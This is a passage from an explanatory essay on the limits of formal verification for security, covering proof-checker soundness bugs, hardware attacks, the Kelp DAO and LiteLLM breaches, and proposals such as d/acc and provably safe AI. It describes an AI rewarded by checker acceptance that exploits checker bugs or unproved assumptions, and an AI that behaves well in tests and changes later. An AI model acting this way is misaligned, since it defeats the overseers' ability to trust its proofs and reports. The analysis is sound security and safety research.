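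Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan had replied to the first reports in February. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), he wrote that the bugs were outside the proofs and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. He took the blame for one bug, which was in a substitute routine that never ran on the machines he used for testing. He also stressed that libcrux was still a pre-release library and that Cryspen documents what it has proved.

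His figures for HACL\*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use, fit what Fonseca and colleagues found. HACL\* has 135,000 lines of generated code and about 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, its developers found two errors in the specifications, while users more commonly found bugs in the unverified code.

Symbolic Software rejected Bhargavan's statement and claimed to have also found bugs in the verified code. It complained that Cryspen had blocked its account on GitHub, where the code is kept, and closed its proposed fixes. Bhargavan later conceded "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*. In April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counted 16 vulnerabilities across six Cryspen projects and extended the criticism to Hax. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification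 Facade*, uses "verification facade" to mean verification that covers less than it appears to.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as verified code. A specification can contain a wrong constant while the program uses the right one. This doesn't harm users, but it makes a complete proof that the program matches the specification impossible. If the program passes the official test examples and the specification would fail them, some link between the two must be missing or merely assumed. So such an error can be harmless today and still show that the proof doesn't protect the next version of the code.

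Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. He reports that the projects differ in how well they document what is proved, whether they rerun the proofs after every change, and how clearly they explain the limits to users. Bhargavan says that Cryspen reruns its proofs before accepting any change and has begun to revise its documentation. Clear documentation also shows attackers which parts are unproved, but they can usually find those parts in the public source code.

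### False theorems that checkers accepted

A checker has a soundness bug if it accepts a proof of something false. One such proof can be used to prove anything, because a contradiction implies every statement. For example, anyone who can prove that 0 equals 1 can also prove that a vulnerable program is safe.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which remains unresolved, says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language.

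The Lean developers' review of the incident, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains how this could happen. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions, and the proof hid an invalid expression there. Nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug made it accept the expression. Nanoda's maintainer had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report of Lean's bug.

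The false disproof was one of several soundness problems that people found in Lean that summer. AI played a part in at least three of these four:

| Problem | Cause | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Bug found with GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed July 22 | A hostile program running alongside the kernel could make it accept a false theorem. | Comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs that may be dishonest |
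| False Collatz disproof, fixed July 28 | The kernel skipped a check. | An up-to-date version of nanoda, but not comparator alone |
| Hash collision, still present on August 10 | The kernel compared expressions partly by short codes, and different expressions can share a code. | Most independent checkers |
| Short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, published September 9 | Lean's compiled code disagreed with Lean's own definitions. | Reading Lean's list of the proof's assumptions |

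The release notes of Lean (2026) give the dates of the July fixes. After the Collatz case, Lean warned that a single proof can exploit bugs in both the kernel and an external checker. In August, Lean reported fixing several more soundness bugs, one of which also affected people who used comparator without an external checker.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an error that the company found while using GPT-5.6 to test a method of reviewing code. The error was in a function that extracts part of a text. The function is defined to return an empty text when asked for a part at an impossibly distant position, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean has a command that lets a proof use the result of compiled code. By combining both answers, the researchers proved that an empty text equals a nonempty one, and Fermat's theorem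 followed. The kernel was not at fault, because anyone who uses that command adds the compiler to the trusted base, and Lean shows this in the list of assumptions.

Other tools have the same kind of weakness. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* says people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. In *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, Max von Hippel, a formal-methods researcher, describes trying an AI model with strong hacking skills on five tools. He reports confirmed soundness bugs in Z3, Rocq, Kani and Verus, but none in ACL2. His brief anecdote gives no details of the bugs, so it doesn't show how hard they would be to exploit. But Philipp's verification tool uses Z3, and Anthropic and Theorem used Rocq to check Claude's proofs about 123 libraries. Those proofs would be in doubt only if one of them relied on such a bug, which somebody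 can test by rerunning them on a repaired version of Rocq.

### Honest and hostile authors

A soundness bug by itself doesn't make any program less safe. An attacker can exploit it where people accept a stranger's code because it comes with a proof, as Necula and Lee's kernel did. For example, a contributor to an open-source library could submit a faster routine with a hidden back door and a false proof that the routine is safe. If the maintainers trust the checker and don't read the code, the back door reaches everyone who installs the library. The thief who forged a withdrawal from Payy similarly exploited a bug in a proof system.

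An honest author would need very bad luck to benefit from such a bug. Suppose that one wrong proof in a million happens to trigger it, and that an honest team submits 1,000 wrong proofs in the course of its work. Suppose also that each checker has, with a probability of 10 percent, a bug that a hostile author knows how to use. If the checkers' bugs are independent, the chance that a false proof gets through is:

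| Author | One checker | Two checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.1 percent | One in a billion |
| Hostile | 10 percent | 1 percent |

The numbers are invented, but they show why years of trouble-free use by mathematicians are weak evidence of how well a checker withstands an attack. A second checker almost removes the danger from honest mistakes, but it helps less against a hostile author, who needs one usable bug in each checker and can combine them in a single proof, as the Collatz case showed.

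An AI system can behave like a hostile author even if nobody intends harm. A model rewarded whenever a checker accepts its work has an incentive to find the checker's weaknesses, and it can try far more proofs than a person can. Philipp's agent turned to unproved assumptions when an honest proof was too hard. Training could also reinforce exploiting a bug in the checker if that were easier than proving the theorem.

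Independence matters more than the number of checkers. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel in the Collatz case because its author had copied that part of the design. Checkers did better on the hash collision. In Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, 12 of the 18 checkers that received the false proof rejected it, including nanoda and the now-repaired official kernel. Four accepted it, though one of these was an old official release and another only reads the file without checking the proof.

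Users also have to install repaired checkers, so checkers have a patch gap too. Von Hippel proposes paying people who find soundness bugs in popular tools and listing these bugs in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Researchers can also prove a checker correct. Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, did this for parts of a Lean kernel and found a soundness bug in the process. Such a proof also needs a checker, but an attacker would then have to defeat both checkers.

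### Whether larger proofs expose errors in smaller ones

Von Hippel worries most about specifications. He argues that nobody can just ask AI to replace old software with proved versions, because much of what the software must do is recorded only in old emails and bug reports, or not recorded at all. Chlipala replied in a comment that this won't matter much in the long run, because a proof about a whole system catches mistakes in the specifications of its inner parts.

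Suppose one developer writes the message routine's length check as a separate function and wrongly specifies that it accepts lengths up to 65. The function meets this specification, so its proof succeeds. Another developer then tries to prove that the whole routine never writes outside its 64-byte buffer. That proof needs the length to be at most 64, but the length check's specification guarantees only that it is at most 65. The proof fails, and the developers discover the error even though no one reviewed that specification.

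KRACK supports Chlipala's argument. The statement about the handshake was true but too weak to guarantee the private traffic people wanted. The gap became visible when researchers modeled the handshake and the encryption together. IronFleet's missing requirement would probably have been found in the same way if someone had tried to prove that a payment service built on IronFleet never pays twice.

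Trying to prove that messages arrive intact would expose one of the two defects in Philipp's collection but could miss the other. FrodoKEM puts each message into 64 numbers. At two bits per number, they can hold 128 bits, but the larger versions of the scheme have messages of 192 or 256 bits, so an attempt to prove that the receiver always recovers the sender's message would have failed. With the SSH error, if the same agent writes both ends of the connection and makes the same mistake in both, the two ends still work together, and a proof that every message arrives intact would succeed. Only a comparison with the published standard, or with somebody else's program, reveals the error.

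A larger proof catches errors in inner specifications that affect its conclusion, but the outermost specification still has to be right. Chlipala expects that people can keep this one simple by redesigning more of the system at once. For a nuclear power plant with old control software, he would have AI redesign the whole plant, with a specification based on the goal of producing electricity safely, instead of reconstructing what the software's engineers intended decades ago. That goal is short, but a formal version would need to define "safely" and describe a great deal of physics. Another commenter offered a more manageable example, a sandbox whose specification is that no program inside it can write to a file outside it. A precise version fits on a few lines, and the details of the operating system become inner specifications that the proof tests.

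Chlipala's approach favors owners who can replace a whole system, and he presents it as a long-term answer. In the meantime, the owner of an old system must either reconstruct its requirements or settle for proving general properties such as memory safety.

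## Attacks on hardware, credentials and people

Even if an owner states the right requirements and proves the whole program against them with a bug-free checker, attackers can still compromise the data through an unmodeled layer, a part of the real system that the proof doesn't describe. This layer usually includes the processor's timing, the password of whoever installs the updates, and how that person reacts to a convincing caller.

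### Reading a secret past a correct check

Most software proofs describe a processor that carries out one instruction after another. When a program reaches a check whose result isn't ready, a real processor saves time by guessing the result and working ahead, then discards the work if the guess was wrong. In January 2018, researchers announced an attack called Spectre that can read secrets through this discarded work. Others have since found variants that exploit other kinds of guesses.

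Suppose a service holds a list *a* of 16 values and lets users ask for one by its position *x*. The service checks that *x < 16*, reads the value at that position, and uses it to pick one of 256 entries in a table *t*. An attacker whose own program runs on the same machine and can also read *t* proceeds like this:

1. The attacker requests many valid positions, until the processor expects the check to pass.
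2. The attacker requests position 1,000. While the result of the check is pending, the processor guesses that it will pass and reads far beyond the end of *a*. The byte there belongs to a password and has the value 83.
3. Still working ahead, the processor loads entry 83 of *t*. A copy lands in the cache, a small and fast memory that programs share.
4. The check fails and the processor discards its results, but the copy stays in the cache.
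5. The attacker measures how long each entry of *t* takes to load. Entry 83 is the fastest, so the byte must be 83.

The owner may have proved that the service never reads outside *a*. The proof still holds for the processor in the model, which stops at the check. But the model includes only the contents of registers and memory, not the cache or timing, so the leak can't appear in it.

Programmers can block this route by computing *x* mod 16 before the read. For 1,000 the result is 8, so the read stays inside the list even if the processor guesses wrong. A proof can cover this fix if its model lets the processor take either branch of every check, because *(x mod 16) < 16* is true whether or not the check passes. Researchers verify programs against Spectre in roughly this way, but each model covers only the kinds of guessing written into it.

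### Memory that changes by itself

Rowhammer breaks a more basic assumption, that reading from memory returns whatever the program last wrote there. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell and arrange the cells in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip renews it, typically every 64 milliseconds. In 2014, researchers showed that activating one row many times between renewals can flip bits in neighboring rows. A program can therefore change data it has no permission to write.

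In the repaired message routine, the check guarantees *len ≤ 64*. If *len* is 64 and the bit worth 128 flips between the check and the copy, *len* becomes 192 and the routine writes 128 bytes past its buffer. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that *len* doesn't change by itself. An attacker would struggle to hit such a short interval, so real attacks target data that stays in memory longer. In 2015, Google researchers flipped bits in the tables that record which memory each program may use, and gained full control of a Linux machine. Manufacturers then added circuits that refresh the memory rows next to a heavily accessed one, but other researchers found access patterns that get past them.

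### Extending proofs to timing and chips

The seL4 project's confidentiality proof leaves out timing, but its developers have worked on the problem. In 2019, a group including Gernot Heiser proposed what they call time protection, and built a version of it into the kernel. When two partitions take turns on a processor core, the kernel does three things:

- It gives each partition its own share of the large cache, and its own copy of the kernel, so that neither can push the other's data out.
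- It clears the core's small caches and its records of past guesses at every switch, because the next partition could learn from what is left there.
- It makes every switch last equally long. Clearing a cache takes longer when the previous partition has written more data, so the duration would itself carry information.

The kernel can do this only as well as the processor allows. On an open RISC-V processor, Heiser and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that software alone could not clear everything, but adding one instruction closed all five leaks they tested. In 2023 the seL4 researchers published a formal description of time protection, designed to connect to the existing confidentiality proof. It doesn't cover programs on different cores that signal to each other by slowing down shared memory, which the kernel cannot strictly divide on ordinary processors.

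Proofs about chips need a stronger specification too. Chip makers have used formal verification since the 1990s, but a proof that a processor carries out every instruction correctly would not have ruled out Spectre, because the affected processors do exactly that. Researchers propose a contract that lists what a chip may reveal through its timing. The chip's designers prove that it reveals nothing else, and programmers prove that their secrets never influence anything on the list. If the contract allowed the chip to reveal the address of every load, including loads after a wrong guess, the proof for the service with the table *t* would fail.

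A contract of this kind can't rule out Rowhammer, because Rowhammer comes from the physics of the memory cells. Engineers can store extra bits for error correction and prove that the correction works whenever at most one bit in each group has flipped. Only measurements can show whether attackers can flip more, and the answer may change when manufacturers shrink the cells. An attacker who holds the device can also measure its power use or disturb it with a laser, and proofs can cover these attacks only by assuming a limit on what the attacker can do.

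Spectre and Rowhammer attacks usually require the attacker to be running code on the victim's machine already. There is little public evidence that criminals use either, and in 2026 they had easier ways to attack.

### The Kelp DAO theft

Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a token backed by deposits of Ethereum's currency, and ran a bridge that let holders move it between blockchains. When somebody locked tokens on one chain, the bridge released the same amount on another. A contract on one blockchain can't see what happens on another, so the bridge relied on a verifier, a group of servers that watched the first chain and signed a message about each deposit. The messaging system came from a company called LayerZero, which also ran the verifier. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) gives this sequence:

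| Date | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| March 6 | Persuaded a LayerZero developer to download a malicious code project, which installed malware that the laptop's security software missed |
| March 30 – April 16 | Entered LayerZero's cloud systems with the developer's session keys and explored them |
| April 16–18 | Altered the running programs on internal servers that tell the verifier what has happened on a blockchain |
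| April 18, 16:30 UTC | Flooded the outside servers that the verifier also consulted, so that it fell back on the altered ones |
| April 18, 17:35 UTC | Got the verifier to sign for a deposit that never happened, and received 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million |

LayerZero required a second login step at the time. A session key shows that its holder has already logged in, so a thief who has one can skip both steps. The altered servers gave false answers only to the verifier and correct ones to the company's monitoring tools. Mandiant and CrowdStrike, two security firms that LayerZero hired, attribute the theft to North Korea with high confidence.

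The day after the theft, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) maintained that the protocol had worked as intended and had no vulnerability. OpenZeppelin, a company that audits smart contracts, agreed that the contracts had performed exactly as written. A proof could have established that the bridge never releases tokens without the verifier's signature, and the theft would not have contradicted it, because the forged message had a valid signature. Kelp DAO's users needed a stronger property:

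*The bridge releases tokens only if somebody has locked the same amount on the other chain.*

This can't be proved from the contract alone, because nothing in the contract connects a signature to a real deposit. The proof also needs the assumption that the verifier never signs a false message. Runtime Verification, the company that tried to prove parts of Plonky3, makes this point in *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026). It argues that to build a formal model of the whole system, the team would have had to name the verifier as something it trusted and work out what a compromised verifier could do. A compromised verifier could release everything the bridge held, about $1.07 billion at the time. Runtime Verification sells this kind of modeling, and a careful reviewer could have seen the danger without it, but OpenZeppelin points out that audits of contract code don't usually cover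 verifier settings.

The bridge had once required signatures from two verifiers. LayerZero reports that Kelp DAO reduced the number to one, against LayerZero's advice. Kelp DAO replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's default, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026). With two verifiers, the proof would assume only that at least one reports accurately, and the thieves would have had to deceive both. A second verifier would help less if both relied on the same outside servers. LayerZero has since stopped signing for any application that uses it as the only verifier.

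### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python library that many companies use to connect their programs to AI models. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two versions of it that stole passwords and keys. They didn't need to touch the source code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's own account, trace the attack to the automated system that tested and published new versions:

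1. The system ran Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems, without fixing which version to use. Attackers had tampered with Trivy.
2. The tampered scanner ran in the same environment as the publishing steps, where it could read the long-lived tokens that authorize new releases.
3. The attackers used a stolen token to upload their own versions to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages.

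LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes how the uploaded versions searched a machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's. Tan repeats a report that at several companies, AI coding assistants with broad permission to install software downloaded the tampered library on their own.

Accounts of the scale differ. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists more than 119,000 downloads and says PyPI blocked the versions 2 hours 32 minutes after they were uploaded. LiteLLM's maintainers say the versions were live for about 40 minutes. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites an independent count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so none of these figures is a count of victims. PyPI adds that attackers can use tokens stolen this way to tamper with more packages,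 and that the cycle continues as long as it yields new credentials.

A proof about LiteLLM's source code would have remained valid but would not have protected anyone who installed the tampered versions. Necula and Lee's scheme could have protected them better, because the receiving machine checks the proof against the code it receives. A machine's owner might require a proof that a package sends secrets only to approved addresses. For LiteLLM, somebody would have to keep the list of approved addresses up to date, because the library normally sends keys to AI providers.

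PyPI advises developers to pin the exact versions they install and wait perhaps three days before accepting a new release, so that others have time to find malware in it. But when a release repairs a flaw that attackers already use, system owners need to install it as soon as it comes out. PyPI therefore recommends that security updates skip the wait, which gives attackers a reason to disguise their versions as security updates.

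### How breaches begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) analyzes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in data from October 2024 to November 2025. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, which Google owns, and SecurityWeek gives Mandiant's separate figures for break-ins to cloud systems. The table shows how the attackers first got in:

| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
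|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | – | 16% |
| Phishing (for Mandiant, by email only) | 16% | 6% | 15% |
| Pretexting (Verizon) or voice phishing (Mandiant) | 6% | 11% | 23% |

Phishing tricks somebody into opening a link or giving away a password. Pretexting builds trust first with an invented situation, often over the phone. Software flaws are the largest single cause in Verizon's data, but stolen credentials and deception together account for slightly more, at 35 percent. People and passwords also matter after the first step. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports Verizon's finding that 39 percent of breaches involved credential abuse at some stage, and 62 percent involved a human element, which includes honest mistakes.

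Software flaws have only just overtaken stolen credentials in Verizon's annual breach reports. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the researchers attribute this more to slow patching than to AI. Organizations fully repaired only 26 percent of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be exploited, down from 38 percent a year earlier. Attackers seem to have moved toward software as it became the easier route, and widespread use of proofs might move them back to stolen credentials.

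Mandiant's cloud cases hint at how that might look. Cloud providers maintain much of the software themselves, which probably makes customers' logins the easier target, and software flaws account for only 6 percent of the cases. This evidence is limited because two criminal groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, were behind much of the voice phishing. Mandiant's general figures also cover only cases where investigators could identify the first way in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

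Estimates of AI's role in these attacks vary. Verizon found that the median attacker in its data had researched or used AI help for 15 documented techniques. Most of the AI-assisted malware did what existing malware already does, and less than 2.5 percent used uncommon techniques. Google does not consider 2025 the year when breaches directly resulted from AI, and blames most intrusions on human and systemic failures. Tan cites two higher estimates. IBM thinks that about one in six corporate breaches in 2025 involved AI in some way. Anthropic claimed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's programming agent for 80 to 90 percent of the work in an espionage campaign, including stealing passwords. These estimates are compatible with Google's view if attackers mostly used AI to do familiar things faster.

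### The cheapest route

If an attacker has several routes into a system and takes the cheapest, the cost of an attack is the minimum of their costs. Suppose that breaking in costs $10,000 through a software flaw, $40,000 by deceiving an employee, and $200,000 through the hardware (all invented figures):

| What the owner does | Software | Deception | Hardware | Cost of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
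| Nothing | $10,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Proves the software | Closed | $40,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Proves the software and blocks hardware attacks | Closed | $40,000 | Closed | $40,000 |
| Proves the software and makes employees harder to deceive | Closed | $150,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |

The proof makes an attack four times as expensive, but attackers can still get in. Any one measure can raise the cost of an attack only to that of the cheapest remaining route, which is now deception. Improving the proof further, or adding one about hardware, wouldn't raise the cost until the owner has dealt with deception.

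Attackers switching to deception would cancel the proof's benefit only if deception cost them about as much as attacking the software. Suppose an attacker considers 100 companies, worth $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $100,000 to break into. If attacking the software costs $10,000, 90 of them are profitable to attack. If all the companies prove their software and the attacker has to use deception at $40,000 each, only 60 are. A third of the attacks stop and the rest move to deception. The attacker's total profit falls from about $4.1 million to $1.8 million, partly because each remaining attack costs more.

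That result depends on most targets being worth only a little more than an attack costs. The difference between $10,000 and $40,000 is irrelevant to thieves who could take $292 million and were willing to spend six weeks on it. An owner with that much to lose has to make every route of attack expensive.

AI can also change these prices. If it lowers the price of a software flaw to $1,000 and of deception to $20,000, proving the software correct makes an attack 20 times as expensive instead of 4 times. If it lowers the price of deception to $4,000 and leaves flaws at $10,000, deception is already the cheapest route, so the proof doesn't make an attack more expensive. Prices also vary between attackers. Lohn points out that insiders can do great damage with little technical skill because they already have access. For them, the cheapest route may be nearly free.

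The model understates the value of proofs by treating the routes as separate. Deceiving an employee often gives the attacker access only to that person's computer, and getting further may require exploiting software. The $40,000 in the table might consist of $35,000 to trick any employee and $5,000 to exploit a flaw between that employee's computer and the payroll system. If the owner proves that ordinary computers can't reach payroll, the attacker has to trick someone who runs payroll, which could cost far more. The HACMS test supports this, because its red team began with the kind of access that deception gives and still couldn't reach the flight controls.

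LayerZero's systems were also partly separated. The company says that the attackers could not get into the verifier, so they altered some of the servers that supplied it with information and then flooded the rest with traffic. Proving the software on those servers correct would not alone have stopped the attackers, because they got in using a developer's valid access.

### One flaw, a million machines

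The kind of route matters as well as its price. Finding a software flaw and writing an exploit is expensive once, and using the exploit on another machine costs almost nothing. Deception usually takes work for each target. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an exploit costs $100,000 to develop and 10 cents per machine to use, and that deceiving one person costs $50 when people do the work and $1 when AI does:

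| Targets | Software flaw | Deception by people | Deception by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,010 | $5,000 | $100 |
| 10,000 | $101,000 | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $200,000 | $50 million | $1 million |

Against a million targets, closing the software route multiplies spending by 250 for attackers without AI, but by only 5 for attackers with it. For an attacker with 100 targets, deception was already cheaper than the software route. Proofs therefore protect best against mass attacks, though cheaper deception would remove part of that protection.

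Deceiving people by phone is expensive today because it needs a human caller, but it also seems to work better than email. In simulated attacks that Verizon examined, the median success rate was 40 percent higher by voice or text message than by email. An AI system that could hold such conversations well would remove most of the cost per target. Companies are also using AI to answer calls. Tan mentions that the security startup CodeWall had an AI agent take over a recruiting platform by phoning its voice bot. A story that fools one company's bot may fool the bots of every company that uses the same supplier, so this kind of deception could spread as easily as a software exploit.

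The LiteLLM attack shows that a stolen credential can already work at that scale if its owner publishes software. One token gave the attackers access to every machine that installed the latest version without checking. Verizon found that outside suppliers had some part in 48 percent of breaches, a share 60 percent higher than the year before. Attackers don't need scale when a single target holds enough money. In early April, attackers stole $285 million from the trading platform Drift after spending weeks deceiving the people whose signatures controlled its funds, according to Runtime Verification.

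Defenders can't prove that employees will never believe a lie, but they can prove limits on what a deceived employee is able to do. For a publisher of software, one such specification is:

*No release goes out unless two different people have approved it.*

A program can enforce this rule, and a proof can show that no sequence of requests gets around it. Attackers then have to deceive two people, as they evidently managed at Drift. Good login methods also move part of the problem from people to software. PyPI recommends hardware keys, which sign a login only for the genuine website, so a user on a fake page can't give away a usable login. It also recommends replacing long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones. After the theft, LayerZero began using short-lived credentials, requiring several people to review changes to access rights, and checking both the device and the session on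 every administrative request.

Most of these measures need no proof and have been available for years, but owners adopt them slowly. In Verizon's data, only 23 percent of outside suppliers had fully fixed missing or badly configured multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts. Resolving half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months.

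## Proofs in defensive accelerationism and provably safe AI

Some strategies rely on proofs for protection. Vitalik Buterin wants inventors and donors to speed up technologies that protect people, including formal verification. Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and other researchers want to use proofs to keep control of advanced AI systems, even hostile ones. Some of these plans work only if proofs favor defenders in general, while others need proofs to help only in a few well-chosen places.

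### What makes a technology defensive

Buterin introduced defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend against attacks, rather than those that make it easier to attack. He defines an attack as doing something against people's interests that they feel they must react to. He credits the underlying idea to effective altruist writers, who call it differential technology development.

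Buterin also has a political reason. Switzerland can leave a lot of power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where defense is hard, people tend to end up under a strong protector. He therefore prefers defenses that don't give more power to a central authority. If computers are secure, for example, governments have less reason to invade everyone's privacy to hunt hackers.

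The essay separates cyber defense from what Buterin calls info defense. In cyber defense, reasonable people easily agree on who the attacker is, as when someone breaks into a wallet. In info defense, such as the fight against misinformation, they often don't. Formal verification fits cyber defense much better because somebody has to write down in advance what counts as a violation, which is workable for a rule like "nobody can spend from a wallet without its key" but not for "nobody posts anything misleading."

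Among machine-checkable outputs, Buterin stressed zero-knowledge proofs in 2023. For example, a citizen can prove that she holds a valid passport from a certain country without revealing who she is, so a website can keep out fake accounts without collecting names. The sequel, *d/acc* (2025), lists formal verification among the technologies that he thinks are now good enough to make much better cybersecurity possible. It also describes an imagined city in 2042 where thousands of people share readings from pocket virus detectors. Before they contribute, their personal AI assistants check formal proofs that the cryptography protecting their data works.

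Buterin admits that some technologies belong on both sides. He writes that nuclear weapons favor attackers, while nuclear power favors neither side. A technology's role can also change over time.

Whether proofs help defenders more than attackers depends on whether the question is about a proof or the AI model that writes it. A proof that a decompression library is memory-safe helps everyone who runs the library and gives attackers little beyond a reason to look elsewhere. An AI model that gets better at writing such proofs probably also gets better at understanding code, which helps attackers too. A donor can therefore fund proved libraries under defensive accelerationism without deciding whether proofs favor defenders in general. Funding a better model on the same grounds also assumes that defenders will gain more from it than attackers.

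### A small proved core

Buterin states the general claim most strongly in his May 2026 essay, *A shallow dive into formal verification*. He traces much of the internet's culture of privacy and freedom to the belief that digital defenses are easier to build than to destroy. He thinks that if this stops being true, security will have to come from the scale of large organizations or from hunting attackers around the world.

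Buterin's actual plan requires much less. He expects AI to produce a lot of hasty, buggier code, and accepts this where the bugs do little harm. Software would divide into a small secure core and insecure edges. Each program at the edge would run in a sandbox with only the permissions it needs. The core would control the sandboxes and anything whose failure would be disastrous, and developers would use AI to make the core smaller and safer instead of adding features. He suggests operating-system kernels, Ethereum, some hardware and the systems behind internet-connected devices as cores. The HACMS researchers had arranged their helicopter's software the same way, with seL4 as the core and Linux at the edge.

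Keeping the core small matters because the effort of a proof seems to grow faster than the code. If it grows with the square of the number of lines, a core with one hundredth of a system's code takes one ten-thousandth of the effort needed to prove the whole system. AI would make both proofs easier, but the whole system would still take much more effort than the core.

Buterin thinks proofs are most useful where the goal is much simpler than the program. His best example is a STARK, a kind of proof that lets someone check a long computation quickly. STARK software is very complicated, but its main security property is short:

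*If the checker accepts the claim that program P turns input x into output y, then P(x) = y, or somebody has broken the hash function that the system uses.*

The component that runs Ethereum's smart contracts is harder to specify, because a long list of rules defines its correct behavior. The evm-asm project is writing a version directly in processor instructions and aims to prove that it matches a slower version written for people to read. People could then inspect the readable version and run the fast one. Buterin concedes that ten matching versions could share the same fatal flaw, though he considers this much less likely than a flaw in one of today's versions.

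### The limits that Buterin concedes

Buterin's earliest cautionary example is a cipher that Michael Rabin published in 1979 with a proof of security. The public key is the product *n* of two secret primes, and the sender encrypts a message *m* as *m²* mod *n*. Rabin proved that anyone who can recover messages can also factor *n*, which people believe is hard for large numbers.

Ronald Rivest pointed out that the proof also gives attackers a way to find the secret primes. If *n* = 77, an attacker can pick 10, compute 10² mod 77 = 23, and trick the key's owner into decrypting 23. Four numbers have the square 23 modulo 77 (10, 32, 45 and 67), and the owner's software can't determine which one the attacker chose. If it returns 45, the attacker subtracts 10 and gets 35. The largest common factor of 35 and 77 is 7, so the secret primes are 7 and 11. An answer of 32 also works, but 10 and 67 don't,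 so the trick succeeds about half the time, and the attacker can repeat it. Rabin's theorem was true, but it covered only attackers who can't get anything decrypted.

A team working on the messaging app Signal has proved a similar kind of theorem in Lean. The theorem is that someone who only listens while two phones agree on a key can't tell that key from a random one, unless they can solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Signal needs further theorems to cover attackers who alter the messages.

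Most of the failures that Buterin lists happened because somebody proved only part of the code or forgot a property that mattered. One of his cases is CompCert, a compiler with a proof that it translates C programs correctly. In 2011, researchers found that it could put the number −44,432 in an instruction that had room only for numbers down to −32,768. The formal model set no limit on the number, on the assumption that the next tool in the chain would catch such errors.

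Proofs about hardware can fail because of an equally small detail. To hide a secret bit from someone who measures a chip's signals, designers can split it into two random-looking bits that are equal if the secret is 0 and different if it is 1. Anyone who sees only one of them learns nothing about the secret. But if both bits travel along the same wire, one after the other, the signal changes exactly when the secret is 1. A proof that assumes attackers see values but not changes will miss this leak.

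Nobody can write down everything users want, and this is the hardest limit to remove. Suppose a wallet's core is proved to sign only payments the user has confirmed on its screen. An attacker takes over a shop's web page and replaces the shop's payment address with his own. The user copies the address, sees the same address on the wallet's screen and confirms, so the money goes to the attacker even though the proof still holds.

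Buterin proposes expressing the same intention in several ways and having a computer check that they agree. A developer might supply a fast program, a readable one, some test cases and a list of properties the program should have, collected from ten friends. Any disagreement reveals a mistake, but a mistake that all of them share goes unnoticed.

The design also protects the edges less than the core. A clinic's appointment program has to read patients' names, so an attacker who takes it over can read them too. The sandbox only stops the attacker from getting beyond the program. Buterin's plan can therefore succeed even if AI helps attackers more than defenders across most software, provided people keep what they most need to protect inside the core.

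### Proofs that restrain a hostile AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro pursue the more ambitious goal of controlling AI that is more intelligent than people. They argue that proofs are the only way to do this. A clever AI could behave well in every test and change its behavior later, but even the most intelligent AI can't do something mathematically impossible.

They don't expect to prove much about a large neural network directly. Instead, they suggest letting AI learn how to do a task and then having other tools extract what it learned as an ordinary program, which comes with a proof. To control what happens outside the computer, they add:

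- **Provably compliant hardware**, which operates only under conditions that a formal specification sets.
- **Provable contracts**, which use such hardware to check that an action meets a specification before it takes place.
- **Provable meta-contracts**, which limit how anyone can create or change the other contracts.

Under a provable contract, a machine that makes DNA to order would refuse any order without a valid certificate that the order complies with the rules. A hostile AI could design a dangerous virus and order its DNA, but it couldn't make a valid certificate for the order. The machine's owner wouldn't need to know what the AI intended.

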